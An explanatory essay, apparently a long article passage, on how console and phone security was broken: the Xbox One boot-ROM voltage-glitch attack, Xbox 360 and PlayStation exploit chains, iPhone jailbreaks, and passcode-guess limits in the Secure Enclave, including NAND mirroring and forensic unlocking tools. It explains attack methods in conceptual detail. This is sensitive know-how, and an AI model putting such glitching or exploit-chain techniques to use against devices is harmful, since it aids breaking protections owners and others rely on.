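Chen's team also planned for a glitch that got past all this. A memory protection unit, a circuit that restricts what each piece of code can reach, divides the security processor's memory into 12 regions. The boot ROM runs its riskier tasks without privileges, each confined to its own region. Someone who takes over the routine that reads flash memory, for instance, controls little else. The program that the boot ROM loads next carries two signatures, one using RSA and one using elliptic curves, so skipping one check is not enough.

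### Finding out what the chip was doing

Gaasedelen started in early 2024 and had never glitched hardware before. The CyberSec Guru probably exaggerates in describing him as working completely blind. Hearn says that somebody had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and convert the images into bytes to get the boot ROM's code. Gaasedelen also used AI tools to write emulators of the boot ROM, on which he could simulate attacks, and it is hard to see how he could have done this without the code. If Hearn is right, the attack depended partly on equipment that Chen's team had assumed no attacker would pay for. Chen's own talk also helped, and another commenter notes that Gaasedelen referred to it extensively.

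He needed a way to tell how far the processor had got in the program, so he measured small changes in the current that the chip drew and learned to recognise patterns in them. The CyberSec Guru calls this differential power analysis, but that term usually means recovering a key by statistics, and he was only using the patterns to follow the program's progress.

Microsoft had left the code for reporting start-up progress in the boot ROM and relied on a single check of a fuse to turn the status codes off. Very early in the start-up, just before that check, the ROM sets up the chip's output pins, which is visible from outside. Using this as a timing landmark, he briefly cut the voltage at about that point, over hundreds of restarts, until the chip got the check wrong and the status codes came back. He could then follow the start-up step by step.

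For the main attack he needed a signal that came a short, fixed time before his target. The chip's power-ready signal was unsuitable because its timing varied by up to a millisecond. Reading the fuses causes tiny voltage dips on another line, so he built a circuit to amplify them. The time between those dips and his target varied by less than a fifth of a microsecond. Few if any of the 37 random pauses can have fallen in that interval, and pauses elsewhere in the program did not affect his timing.

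### Two glitches in one start

Gaasedelen found the second glitch first. The boot ROM copies the header of the next program from flash memory, where an attacker can put any data. The data passes through the processor's registers, which hold its working values. When the copy is finished, an instruction restores the registers' earlier values, including the address the processor should return to. If a glitch disrupts that instruction, some of the attacker's data stays in the registers and the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose. Gaasedelen could tell this had worked because the chip reported a failed attempt to fetch an instruction.

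It gained him very little at first. The copying routine was confined to its own region of memory, so his code was confined too. He had to prevent the memory protection from being there at all. The complete attack goes like this:

1. The boot ROM works through a loop that sets up the 12 memory regions, after which it should turn the protection on. The first glitch makes it leave the loop early and skip that instruction. Code anywhere in the security processor's memory can now read, change or run anything else there.
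2. The boot ROM copies the header. The second glitch makes the processor jump into the header, which contains a small program written by the attacker.
3. That program overwrites values that the privileged part of the boot ROM had saved for later. When the privileged part resumes, it continues with the attacker's values, and the attacker has full control.

The checkpoints evidently did not detect the early exit from the loop. The two signatures did not help either, because the attack was over before the boot ROM checked them. The signatures would have hindered someone who glitched the comparison, as GliGli had done on the Xbox 360.

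Gaasedelen then read out all the fuses and used the encryption circuits to decrypt the next stages of start-up. At that point the chip has not yet erased the root of the key tree or rejected any old software. An attacker who starts there has access to all the layers above the boot ROM, which Microsoft had carefully separated. TechSpot writes that the attack makes private keys accessible, but these cannot include the key Microsoft uses to sign software, because it is not in the console. The attacker does not need that key, since he can skip the signature check.

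The Xbox One also sends attestations to Microsoft's online service. Hearn thinks an attacker who controlled a console could make it do anything without the service detecting it, but the service could still identify the console as a 2013 model. Microsoft could therefore stop trusting that model, though this would also shut out people who had never altered their consoles. He adds that Microsoft has other ways to look for altered consoles, but they would be less reliable than before.

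### One in ten thousand, or one in a million

Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at around 1%. The chance that both work in the same start is then

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. (This assumes that the second 1% applies to starts in which the first glitch has already worked.) Some reports of the talk give the chance as one in a million instead.

The working time makes it possible to choose between them. According to The CyberSec Guru, the finished attack succeeds within 1 to 30 minutes. Suppose that the average is 10 minutes. By the arithmetic of repeated tries, about one attack in ten would then succeed in the first minute and about one in twenty would take longer than 30, which fits the reported range well. At 1 in 10,000, a 10-minute average allows

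600 seconds / 10,000 = 0.06 seconds per try

This is plausible for an attack so early in start-up. At one in a million, each try would have to take 0.0006 seconds, and the power-ready signal alone varies by more than that. So 1 in 10,000 is the better figure for the finished attack, and one in a million probably applies to the search for the right timing, which took millions of tries.

That search would have been hopeless without the status codes and error reports. As an illustration, suppose that each glitch has 1,000 possible timings and works 1% of the time at the right one. If the attacker can see when each glitch succeeds, he can search for them separately:

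2 × 1,000 × 100 = 200,000 tries

At 0.06 seconds each, that takes a little over three hours. If he can see only whether the whole attack has worked, he must search for both at once:

1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 billion tries

That would take 19 years. The real search was harder than the first case because turning off the memory protection changed the timing of the second glitch, so he had to find it again. The restarts wore out several of the console's flash memory chips, which he replaced with an industrial type.

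### What the attack cost

The research took one person about two years, with an oscilloscope, a logic analyser and measuring circuits he built himself. In the notation used earlier, A − L was about ten years for his attempt and F − A was about two. Other people may have tried before him and given up. Some may not have tried because Microsoft had let owners install their own programs through an official developer mode since 2016, as Kotaku points out.

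Repeating the attack takes much less: a cheap microcontroller, a transistor, a few wires, and removing some small components from the board. The CyberSec Guru suggests that hobbyists could shorten the wait to a few seconds. That is speculation, but hobbyists did improve the Xbox 360 attack by about that much.

Chen's budget can now be roughly checked. If the development cost, D, is $400,000 for two years of a specialist's time, and the cost per console, c, is $50 for parts and labour, the total price per console falls below $600 once about 730 owners use the attack. Both inputs are guesses, but even a development cost ten times higher would require only about 7,300 owners, out of tens of millions of consoles sold. The design held because D was high and nobody had paid it, even though c was not high.

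Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, so the break hardly matters to it commercially. Commenters in the Hacker News thread regard the design as a triumph because the break came so long after production ended. Gaasedelen says he no longer plays games and wanted the attack for repair and preservation. For example, each console's disc drive works only with the circuit board it was paired with at the factory, and Bliss makes it possible to undo that pairing.

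### Later models, and what has happened since March 2026

Gaasedelen demonstrated Bliss only on the original model. Microsoft had put circuits in the chip to detect sudden drops in voltage, and it had turned them on by the end of 2014. The original model stayed on sale until 2016, so its later units presumably have these circuits turned on, and Bliss may not work on them. Starting with the Xbox One S in 2016, Microsoft also split the security processor's work between two cores, one of which handles resets.

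These changes may not be enough, since Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that acts on the monitors' warnings. He had already made the chip misjudge the fuse setting for the status codes. But he has not shown such an attack on a later console, and he said he had no plans to attack one.

Another countermeasure, called lockstep, has two processors run the same program while a circuit stops the chip if their results differ. One commenter in the thread suggests running the second processor a couple of cycles behind the first, so that a single glitch hits the two at different instructions. Another commenter, Retr0id, doesn't know whether Microsoft uses lockstep but says Nintendo's Switch 2 uses it in its start-up and security processors.

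Since March, hobbyists have been trying to repeat Bliss on the original model. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, Torus describes restoring the status codes, the first and easiest of the three glitches Gaasedelen presented. The transistors were poorly suited to this, so Torus stacked two to get a deep enough voltage drop, and also lost a week or two to a wrongly labelled component. Circuit diagrams leaked years earlier helped Torus find the right points on the board. The post does not cover the main attack, and Torus planned to take a break before trying the rest.

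There was plenty of other console hacking in 2026. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod*, describes people using AI tools to modify PlayStation 5 consoles and move old Xbox games to phones and web browsers. But by December nobody had published a break of a later Xbox's boot ROM. The Xbox One S had been out for more than ten years by then, and the Xbox Series X for six. No one has described a sustained public attempt on either console's boot ROM, so the glitch monitors may be very good or may just be untested.

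## Flaws in the software above the boot ROM

The Xbox One's boot ROM held out for twelve years, but most people who have hacked a console or an iPhone did so without attacking the boot ROM. They let the device start normally, with every signature correct, and then took over the approved software while it ran. The maker can patch that software, so a device may be hacked and secured again many times during its life.

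### One flaw for each layer

Such an attack usually combines several flaws, one for each layer of software. It begins at an entry point, a program that handles data from outside, such as a browser, a messaging app or a game that loads a saved file. *This Is For The Pwners* (Meffre, 2020) describes the typical sequence on the PlayStation 4. A web page exploits a flaw in WebKit, which the console's browser uses to display pages, and the attacker gains control of the browser. The browser runs in a sandbox, so the operating system limits what it can reach. The attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to remove those limits. If the device has a hypervisor, the attacker may need another flaw there.

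All the flaws have to be present in the same version of the firmware. If the entry point works up to version E, the kernel flaw up to version K and the hypervisor flaw up to version H, the whole attack works only up to

min(E, K, H)

*PsFree* (2023) announced a browser exploit that worked on the PlayStation 5 up to version 5.50. Lapse, a kernel exploit from May 2025, worked up to version 10.01. Together they worked only up to 5.50, and *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025) reported no known practical entry point for newer versions. Sony can therefore block a kernel exploit for many owners by fixing the browser, even if it hasn't found the kernel flaw.

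Some entry points are hard to close. PSDevWiki describes one that uses an altered saved game for *Okage: Shadow King*, a PlayStation 2 title that newer consoles run in Sony's emulator. It still worked on version 11.00 of the PlayStation 4 firmware and version 8.00 of the PlayStation 5's. Other attacks reach the kernel without needing a game. PPPwn, which security engineer Andy Nguyen published in 2024 under the name TheFlow, attacks the PlayStation 4's kernel directly through the network, as ironPeak's *The Bug That Outlived Dial-Up* (2026) explains. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities has listed the underlying flaw since 2006, seven years before the console went on sale.

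Adding a layer also adds code, which may have flaws. Beer (2023), of Google's Project Zero, studied an iPhone exploit that had to get past a sandbox around the phone's graphics software. The attackers used a basic error in the sandbox's communication code, in the part that supported a disabled feature. Beer thinks a simple automated test would probably have found the error in seconds. But he points out that attackers now have to defeat the sandbox whenever they want to reach the graphics driver.

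### Xbox 360: a check on half a number

The Xbox 360's hypervisor offered the operating system a list of numbered services. When a request came in, the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit service number to see whether it was on the list. It then used all 64 bits to look up the address of the service.

Suppose the list has 100 entries and an attacker asks for service number

2^32 + 5 = 4,294,967,301

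The lower 32 bits of this number equal 5, so the request passes the check. The hypervisor then looks up entry 4,294,967,301, far beyond the end of the list, and jumps to the address stored there. On this console, the upper bits of an address also controlled whether the processor decrypted what it read. By choosing those bits, hackers could make the hypervisor read the jump address from unencrypted memory they had filled themselves.

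The attack started from a game based on the film *King Kong*. The game did not verify the small graphics programs on its disc, and the graphics chip could write to memory that the hypervisor did not protect. An owner needed an altered copy of the disc and a disc drive with altered software. People were already using such drives to play copied games.

An anonymous advisory on the Bugtraq mailing list gives the dates. Microsoft introduced the flaw in an update on 31 October 2006. The hackers had a working attack by 16 November, demonstrated it publicly on 30 December, and gave Microsoft the details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft released a fix on 9 January, and the hackers published the details on 28 February. The hypervisor had been sound at launch, and the flaw was in current software for only ten weeks.

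Fuses in the chip should have stopped anyone from going back to the flawed version, but in 2009 hackers got round them. In a special state intended for the factory, the start-up code would load the old version whatever the fuses recorded. A console in this state could not run games, so the hackers could not use the *King Kong* disc. Instead, they used a debug port and the console's power controller to get their own data into memory, then exploited the same faulty check. Microsoft had fixed the flaw within a week of hearing the details, but more than two and a half years later it could be exploited again on fully patched consoles. Microsoft closed this route with an update in the summer of 2009.

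### Xbox One: control of the wrong operating system

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick, a researcher who uses the name carrot_c4k3, published a kernel exploit for the Xbox One called Collateral Damage. It also worked on the newer Xbox Series consoles. The entry point was Game Script, an app from Microsoft's store. The kernel flaw was in code that the console shares with Windows. The kernel checked a value in memory and later read it again, so an attacker could change it in between. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on PCs in June.

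The Collateral Damage exploit let Xbox One owners run their own programs but not copied games. The console runs apps and games in separate operating systems, with a host operating system in charge of both. The separation that Chen's team had built between these layers worked in this case, and the exploit took over only the operating system for apps. The exploit also needed particular firmware versions, which Microsoft soon replaced.

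### PlayStation 4: repairs that left the cause in place

The PlayStation 4 had no hypervisor, so an attacker needed only an entry point and one kernel flaw to play copied games. The table lists the main public exploits for the PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5.

| Published | Newest firmware reached | Layer defeated |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | PlayStation 4, 4.05 | Kernel |
| May 2018 | PlayStation 4, 5.05 | Kernel |
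| December 2021 | PlayStation 4, 9.00 | Kernel |
| October 2022 | PlayStation 5, 4.03 (soon extended to 4.50) | Kernel, in part |
| May 2024 | PlayStation 4, 11.00 | Kernel, through the network |
| October 2024 | PlayStation 5, 2.50 | Hypervisor |
| May 2025 | PlayStation 4, 12.02; PlayStation 5, 10.01 | Kernel |
| September 2026 | PlayStation 5, 13.60 | Kernel |
| October 2026 | PlayStation 5, 13.60 | Hypervisor |

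Sony made the PS4 harder to attack over time. On version 1.76 of the system software, a program with few privileges could get memory that was both writable and executable. By version 4.05, according to Exploit-DB's *Sony Playstation 4 (PS4)*, Sony had removed that ability from the browser, so attackers had to build their programs from pieces of existing code.

Some repairs blocked an attack without correcting the underlying flaw. A kernel driver that filters network traffic didn't lock its data, so two tasks could use the same data at the same time. According to a write-up on Exploit-DB, Sony's fix didn't add the lock, and a very similar attack worked on later versions. Sony finally stopped the browser from opening the driver, which prevented access to the flaw but didn't correct it.

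In September 2022 Vice's *Sony reintroduced a PS4 bug on PS5* reported that Nguyen had found another recurring flaw, one in the PlayStation 5 that Sony had already fixed on the PlayStation 4. Sony paid him $10,000. About two weeks later the hacker SpecterDev published the first kernel exploit for the PlayStation 5, using a flaw in its networking code. Anyone who had kept the PlayStation 4 research had a head start in attacking the newer console.

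### PlayStation 5: code that runs but cannot be read

SpecterDev's exploit came 23 months after the PlayStation 5's launch. According to *Released! PS5 Kernel exploit + Webkit vulnerability for Firmware 4.03* (2022), it succeeded about 30% of the time and let attackers read and write the kernel's data, but the hypervisor prevented them from running their own code in the kernel.

On the PlayStation 5, the processor looks up every memory address in two page tables, one after the other. The kernel's table gives what looks like a physical address, and a second table, which only the hypervisor can change, gives the real one. playstationdev.wiki calls the hypervisor the ultimate authority on memory, because an attacker who alters the kernel's table is still limited by the hypervisor's. The hypervisor also guards the settings that turn the processor's other protections on and off. It accepts few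 kinds of request from the kernel (PS5Dev counted 16 in version 3.00), so an attacker has little to test.

The hypervisor's table marks the kernel's code as execute-only, so the processor may run it but no program may read it as data. This hinders attackers, who look for flaws by reading code. According to the PS5 Developer wiki, hackers probably had to defeat the hypervisor before they could read the kernel, but would find it hard to learn how without reading the kernel first.

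Attackers could do a good deal on the PS5 without breaking its hypervisor. *PS5: SpecterDev presents Hypervisor “Byepervisor” exploit* (2024) mentions a tool called kstuff, which alters the processor's working values as the kernel runs. This changes the results of Sony's kernel code without changing the code itself. That was enough to run home-made programs or copied games.

In October 2024, nearly four years after launch, SpecterDev presented two flaws in the hypervisor itself. He wrote in the abstract of his talk, *Byepervisor* (SpecterDev, 2024), that the hypervisor had until then largely succeeded in protecting the kernel on every firmware version. His attack worked only on versions up to 2.50. According to PS5Dev's *Byepervisor*, one flaw was that the hypervisor kept a table of code addresses in memory it shared with the kernel. An attacker who controlled the kernel could replace an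 address in the table, then send the matching request to make the hypervisor jump to the new address. As on the Xbox 360, the hypervisor trusted an address that the attacker could choose. The other flaw involved settings that Sony uses for testing, which the kernel could also alter.

Sony later moved the hypervisor out of the memory it shared with the kernel, and the 2024 attack did not work on newer versions. But it let hackers read the early kernel in full and look for mistakes that had survived into later ones.

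Some kernel attacks needed patience more than access. *P2JB*, short for "Patience to Jailbreak", covers versions 11.00 to 12.00. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using the record of a program's privileges. A certain faulty request adds one to the count, and the kernel never subtracts it. The counter has 32 bits, so after

2^32 = 4,294,967,296

faulty requests it returns to zero. The kernel can then release the record's memory while the program is still using it, which creates a use-after-free, the kind of error behind checkm8. At a million requests a second, which is only an illustration, this would take about 72 minutes.

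### September and October 2026

On 29 September 2026 hackers released an exploit called Relapse. *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (Harper, 2026) reports that it combines a browser flaw with a kernel flaw and works on every PlayStation 5 firmware version from 7.00 to 13.60, including on the PlayStation 5 Pro. Version 13.60 was about two months old at the time. Owners could run Linux and home-made programs, and TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* reports that they could also run copies of games released that month. The process takes less than a minute.

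Harper connects Relapse to the leak of the console's boot ROM keys nine months earlier. Neither article explains the link, but it is plausible. If the keys helped hackers decrypt Sony's system software on a PC, they could read code there that execute-only memory hides on the console.

About two weeks later, a researcher called Sonic-Iso broke the hypervisor on the same versions. *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) describes the attack, Byepervisor Reborn. When the console wakes from rest mode, it briefly sets up memory addresses incorrectly, and the attack uses this error to read and write the hypervisor's memory. Nvidia's Tegra chips had a flaw at the same point, when they restored saved settings after sleep. A waking system has to rebuild its protections, as it does at startup, but it relies partly on memory that an attacker may have tampered with.

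Nearly six years after the PlayStation 5's launch, attackers could therefore control every layer of software that its main processor runs, even on consoles with firmware from that summer. The attacks did not require defeating the boot ROM, which nobody had publicly shown how to do on a retail console.

### Whether patches keep up with exploits

Sony released its updates before both publications. Version 14.00, on which Relapse does not work, came out about two weeks before Relapse. Version 14.10, which fixed the hypervisor flaw, was out by the time Matteo wrote about it on 14 October. On 20 October, Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, reported a video of an apparent kernel exploit on the newest firmware, but the video alone does not enable anyone else to jailbreak a console.

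A patch protects only consoles that install it. TechSpot notes that most PlayStation 5 consoles in shops at the end of September still had vulnerable firmware. Sony can push owners to update. New games usually require recent firmware, and Harper warns that Sony can permanently ban the account and console of anyone it catches using an exploit. *Grand Theft Auto VI*, due on 19 November, was a download-only release, so an owner would have to choose between buying it and keeping an exploitable console.

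Publication dates are also weak evidence of who found a flaw first, because finders choose when to publish. According to Multiplayer.it's *Hacker segnala una falla a Sony*, Nguyen found a flaw in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor in 2025 and did not tell Sony. He was using it to get Linux running on newer consoles. *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that Nguyen wanted to wait until after GTA 6's release, so that people could update their consoles, buy the game and still use Linux, and that he probably planned to publish in 2027. That would have left a year or two between discovery and publication, during which anyone relying on public evidence would have thought the newest PlayStation 5's hypervisor was intact.

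Money affects these decisions. When Sony opened its reward programme to the public, it announced that payments for critical PlayStation 4 flaws would start at $50,000. The programme lets a finder publish only if Sony agrees, which some hackers resent. *TheFloW discloses potential PS5 Kernel Exploit* (2025) defends the programme because its writer has never, in nearly twenty years, seen the community able to raise $10,000 regularly for each exploit. Notebookcheck's *YouTuber offers $15K to bypass PS5 hypervisor* reports that in 2026 the consumer advocate Louis Rossmann's organisation offered $15,000 for a bypass that would let owners install another operating system. That is less than a third of Sony's minimum for a critical PlayStation 4 flaw.

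### iPhone: 326 days, or a few weeks

iPhone owners use the word jailbreak for an exploit that lets them install software Apple has not approved. The first public one for iOS 26 appeared in August 2026. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* describes the tool, Dopamine 3.0, by the developer Lars Fröder. For iOS 26 it supports only devices with A12 and A13 chips, the two generations with the USB flaw that Paradigm Shift had published in June, and only the first two versions of the system, 26.0 and 26.0.1. TechSpot does not say whether Dopamine uses that flaw.

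On phones with A14 to A17 chips, the public tool Dopamine supports versions up to iOS 17.3.1, which Apple released in February 2024. Up-to-date phones were running software about two and a half years newer than that. By this measure, Apple had done much better than Sony.

Two months later the security company Calif demonstrated a jailbreak for iOS 27.0.1, then the current version. According to *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*, the victim only has to open a PDF sent through iMessage or Signal. The jailbreak survives a restart without needing a computer to restore it, which no other jailbreak had done since iOS 9. Calif showed that almost the same attack worked on the new folding iPhone Duo with iOS 27.1.

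Calif decided not to release the tool, so ordinary owners still had no way to jailbreak a current iPhone. Calif had reported some of the flaws to Apple and planned to disclose the rest, and Apple had already fixed most of them in iOS 27.2, due the same week. The 326 days measure the time until somebody gave away a working tool. Calif's result suggests that a professional team can get into new software within weeks of its release. Such a team could sell its work instead, and outsiders would then not know when it had succeeded.

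Calif's attack could survive a restart without defeating the boot ROM. A phone can start with every signature correct and then load a file that the attacker left among its data, and that file exploits a flaw in the approved software again.

### What the finders say about AI

On 15 September 2026 a hacker called Jordy reported to Sony the PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw that Nguyen had been keeping. Jordy says that Nguyen had not shared it and that he found it independently with his "trusty AI clanker machine", as Zwiezen quotes him. Nguyen asked Jordy to keep quiet until the game was out, and Jordy agreed. Then a third person found the same flaw, also with generative AI, according to 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026). Jordy decided that others would soon find it too and that somebody else would collect the reward. He has said that his mother's serious illness also influenced him.

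PCWPlus' *Több mint 16 millió forintott fizetett a Sony egy etikus hackernek* reports that Sony paid Jordy $50,000 and that the public record showed the case as closed by 15 October, a month after his report. GAMINGbible's *PlayStation user nets $50,000 after reporting PS5 exploit in lesser-known rewards scheme* (2026) notes that the record does not name the flaw. It may be the one that Byepervisor Reborn exploits. Sony fixed that flaw in version 14.10, which is consistent with Multiplayer.it's report that Jordy's flaw affected versions 13.60 to 14.00, but none of these accounts says that the two are the same. Jordy's payment is separate from an earlier $50,000 reward that Aapo Oksman received for a different PlayStation flaw, described in De Meo's *A PlayStation Console Critical Vulnerability Was Recently Fixed*.

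Nguyen gave up his work on the PlayStation 5 in response, complaining that the scene had turned into "a bunch of noobs using LLMs and writing hacks they don't even understand". If he is right about their skill, the result is more striking, because beginners found a flaw in the console's best-defended layer of software. Calif, an expert team, gives a more modest account, saying that AI helped find the flaws alongside human knowledge. Neither Jordy nor Calif has explained in these reports how much of the work the AI did, how long it took or what it cost.

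This case suggests that more people can now find flaws like the one in the hypervisor. It does not show AI finding something that people could not, because an expert had already found that flaw in 2025. Several groups also found the Tegra flaw independently, without AI of this kind, but they were searching a short program with an obvious mistake in it. If many people search the same code with AI tools, the maker will probably learn sooner about a flaw that one of them is hiding. Hobbyists like Nguyen, and anyone else who collects flaws without reporting them, would then find it harder to keep those flaws secret. But the maker can act on a report only when the flaw is in software that it can replace.

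## The iPhone's Secure Enclave and the limit on passcode guesses

A jailbreak gives someone control of an iPhone's main processor. If the phone has just been switched on, they still can't read most of the owner's files, because the keys to them depend on the passcode. The passcode is often only four or six digits long, so they could try to guess it by going through every combination. On every iPhone since the 5s of 2013, the Secure Enclave slows down this guessing and limits the number of tries.

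### Why the attacker needs the phone itself

*Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes the Enclave as a security processor with its own boot ROM and encryption circuits and an encrypted area of memory. The main chip's fuses hold a random key, called the UID, that is different in every phone. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the Enclave has generated this key in the factory, so Apple and its suppliers never see it. The Enclave's software can have the circuits encrypt data with the UID, but it cannot read the key.

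When someone enters a passcode, the Enclave mixes it with the UID to make a key:

K = f(passcode, UID)

The phone needs K to unlock the keys to the files. An attacker can copy the encrypted files to a powerful computer, but testing a passcode requires the UID, so every guess has to be made on that phone.

Apple also makes f slow on purpose by repeating the calculation many times. It sets the number of repetitions so that one guess takes about 80 milliseconds, according to its *Passcodes and passwords*. Gruber (2016) quoted the same figure in February of that year. The chips have become much faster since then, so Apple has presumably raised the number of repetitions to match.

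Trying all N possible passcodes takes N × 0.08 seconds, and the average search takes half that. The last column of the table applies to a phone that allows only ten guesses and whose owner chose the passcode at random.

| Passcode | Possibilities | Time to try them all at 80 ms | Chance of success in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 22 hours | 1 in 100,000 |
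| 6 lowercase letters and digits | 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 1 in 218 million |
| 8 lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 7,150 years | 1 in 282 billion |

The Enclave enforces the limit by making the user wait after wrong guesses. There is no wait after the first three. After the fourth the wait is 1 minute, and it rises through 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 3 hours to 8 hours after the ninth. Ten guesses therefore take at least 12 hours and 21 minutes. After the tenth the phone disables itself, or erases its contents if the owner has chosen that setting. If the phone is restarted during a wait, the wait starts over.

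A short passcode's security depends almost entirely on the guess counter. Without it, an attacker could try every four-digit passcode in 13 minutes, so most attacks on locked iPhones have aimed at the counter. A random eight-character password would be safe even without the counter, as long as the UID stayed secret.

Reading the UID would be a more complete break, because the attacker could then run the calculation on many machines at once. A thousand processors, each as fast as the phone, could finish the 5.5 years of guessing in two days. In 2021 Oleksiy Lisovets and colleagues reported in *Let's Take it Offline* that they had recovered the UID of an iPhone 4, which has no Enclave, from a side channel after measuring hundreds of millions of encryptions. According to Apple's guide, countermeasures against this kind of power analysis began with the A9.

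### San Bernardino: a counter that an attacker could reset

In December 2015 the FBI recovered an iPhone 5c that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The 5c has no Secure Enclave. It mixes the passcode with a unique ID (UID) in the main chip, so guesses still have to be made on the phone itself, but the operating system counts them and keeps the count in ordinary flash memory.

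*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) summarises the dispute that followed. The FBI asked the National Security Agency for help, but the agency could not get into the phone. The FBI then asked Apple for a special version of iOS without the limits. Only Apple could make one, because the phone would not run software without Apple's signature. Apple refused, and a magistrate judge ordered it to comply. Less than 24 hours before a hearing in March 2016, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and later that month it announced it had the data.

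The FBI had bought its method of unlocking the phone from an outside party. Its director, James Comey, hinted that the price was above $1.3 million, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later said it was $900,000. In 2021 *The Washington Post* identified the seller as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. The FBI never published the method.

Several outside experts had suggested a simpler method of copying the flash memory, making some guesses, then restoring the old contents to return the count to zero. Comey told reporters on 24 March that this "doesn't work". By September Sergei Skorobogatov, the Cambridge researcher who had earlier caused faults in chips with a camera flash, had made it work using less than $100 of parts and some phones from eBay.

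He removed the memory chip from the circuit board, put it on a connector and saved a copy of its contents. The phone allowed six guesses before it imposed a wait of a minute. He made six, switched the phone off, restored the memory and started again. Each round took about 90 seconds, so all the four-digit passcodes would take

(10,000 / 6) × 90 = 150,000 seconds

or about 42 hours. Six digits would need more than 160,000 rewrites, and flash memory of this type survives only a few thousand.

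To get round that, he needed copies that could replace the original chip, which was much harder because the phone would not start from a plain copy. He found that it also read some hidden pages of memory, using commands that ran at about 1 MHz but contained short bursts of data at 256 megabytes a second. Most people recording the signals would have missed the bursts. Once he had copied the hidden pages too, the duplicate worked, and he could prepare one copy while using another. That cut each round of guesses to 45 seconds, so trying every four-digit passcode would take about 21 hours, and every six-digit passcode about three months.

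Skorobogatov dismissed most of Apple's obstacles as security through obscurity. They did slow him down, as did glue, distorted signals and corrupted memory, but none of them addressed the flaw, which was that the phone could not tell an old copy of its memory from the current one. Console makers use fuses to stop owners from going back to old software for the same reason.

The 5c also contained the checkm8 flaw, which nobody had yet published in 2016. With it, the FBI could have run its own software on the phone without Apple's signature. In 2020 Elcomsoft released a tool that does this on the 5c and makes about 13.6 guesses a second, or one every 74 milliseconds, which is close to Apple's figure. At that rate, trying every six-digit passcode takes about 20 hours.

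The court case was about forcing Apple to provide something the chip already allowed. The NSA's failure is weaker evidence of the phone's security than it looks, since a hobbyist found the boot ROM flaw two years later and one academic reset the passcode-guess counter within months.

### GrayKey and Cellebrite

Two years after San Bernardino, police forces could buy this kind of access as a product. In March 2018 the security company Malwarebytes described GrayKey, a small box made by the American start-up Grayshift, now part of Magnet Forensics. One version cost $15,000 for 300 uses, or $50 a phone, compared with $900,000 for the San Bernardino phone. Another cost $30,000, worked offline and had no limit on uses. In terms of Chen's budget for the Xbox One, Grayshift was dividing the development cost, D, among many customers.

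GrayKey worked on phones with an Enclave. Malwarebytes reported that it took from a couple of hours to three days or more to find a passcode, with six-digit passcodes taking the longest. Three days for a million guesses is 0.26 seconds per guess, about three times as long as the Enclave's calculation takes. GrayKey had therefore removed or greatly weakened the waits between guesses, but it still had to make the guesses on the phone. Grayshift did not explain how GrayKey got around the waits.

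Investigators who had GrayKey still could not unlock every iPhone. In October 2018 *Forbes* reported that Apple's new iOS 12 had limited the tool to extracting unencrypted files and some data about encrypted ones. Since Apple did this with software, the method evidently depended on a flaw that Apple could patch. In US court records from January 2019, federal agents were still reporting iPhones that they could not process because of a PIN.

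The Israeli company Cellebrite has sold similar services for longer. It also unlocks phones that police send to its laboratories, of which it has ten, according to company text quoted in the forum thread *Updated Cellebrite iPhone Support Matrix Leak*. This helps Cellebrite keep a valuable exploit secret, because customers never receive a copy they could leak and Apple cannot buy one to study.

The best public evidence of what Cellebrite can do comes from the tables of phone models and iOS versions it writes for customers. These are more reliable than advertising because customers would soon notice a false entry. 404 Media's *Leaked Docs Show What Phones Cellebrite Can (and Can’t) Unlock* verified a set from April 2024. According to 9to5Mac's *Cellebrite can’t unlock many iPhones* (2024), Cellebrite had no access to phones running iOS 17.4 or later. It also lacked access to most models running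 versions 17.1 to 17.3.1, though the table listed it as coming soon. On those versions, it could access only the iPhone XR and iPhone 11, because of flaws in their hardware.

Headlines about this leak made Cellebrite look weaker than it was. In April, iOS 17.4 was about a month old and iOS 17.1 about six months old. Press reports appeared in July, when a newer table was already circulating, and a member of the forum complained that many sites had treated the April table as current. The tables show that Cellebrite usually catches up with Apple after some months. That is soon enough for a phone in an evidence locker, unless the phone updates or restarts in the meantime.

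### Flaws in the Enclave itself

Apple encrypts the Enclave's software, so outsiders could not read it for almost four years, until a hacker called xerub published the decryption key for the iPhone 5s in August 2017. Researchers could then look for mistakes in the Enclave's code. The key, which is the same for every iPhone 5s, did not unlock anybody's phone, because the owner's data is protected by a UID that is different in each phone. The 2025 leak of the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys was similar.

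In July 2020, the Chinese group Pangu announced a more serious discovery, a flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM. The Enclave depends on the main processor when it starts. According to Apple's guide, iBoot, which runs on the main processor, assigns the Enclave an area of memory, and the main processor then sends the Enclave its software. The Enclave's boot ROM encrypts the memory and checks the software's signature. Someone who has already taken over the main processor with checkm8 can interfere with these steps, and Pangu had found a way to use that to take control of the Enclave.

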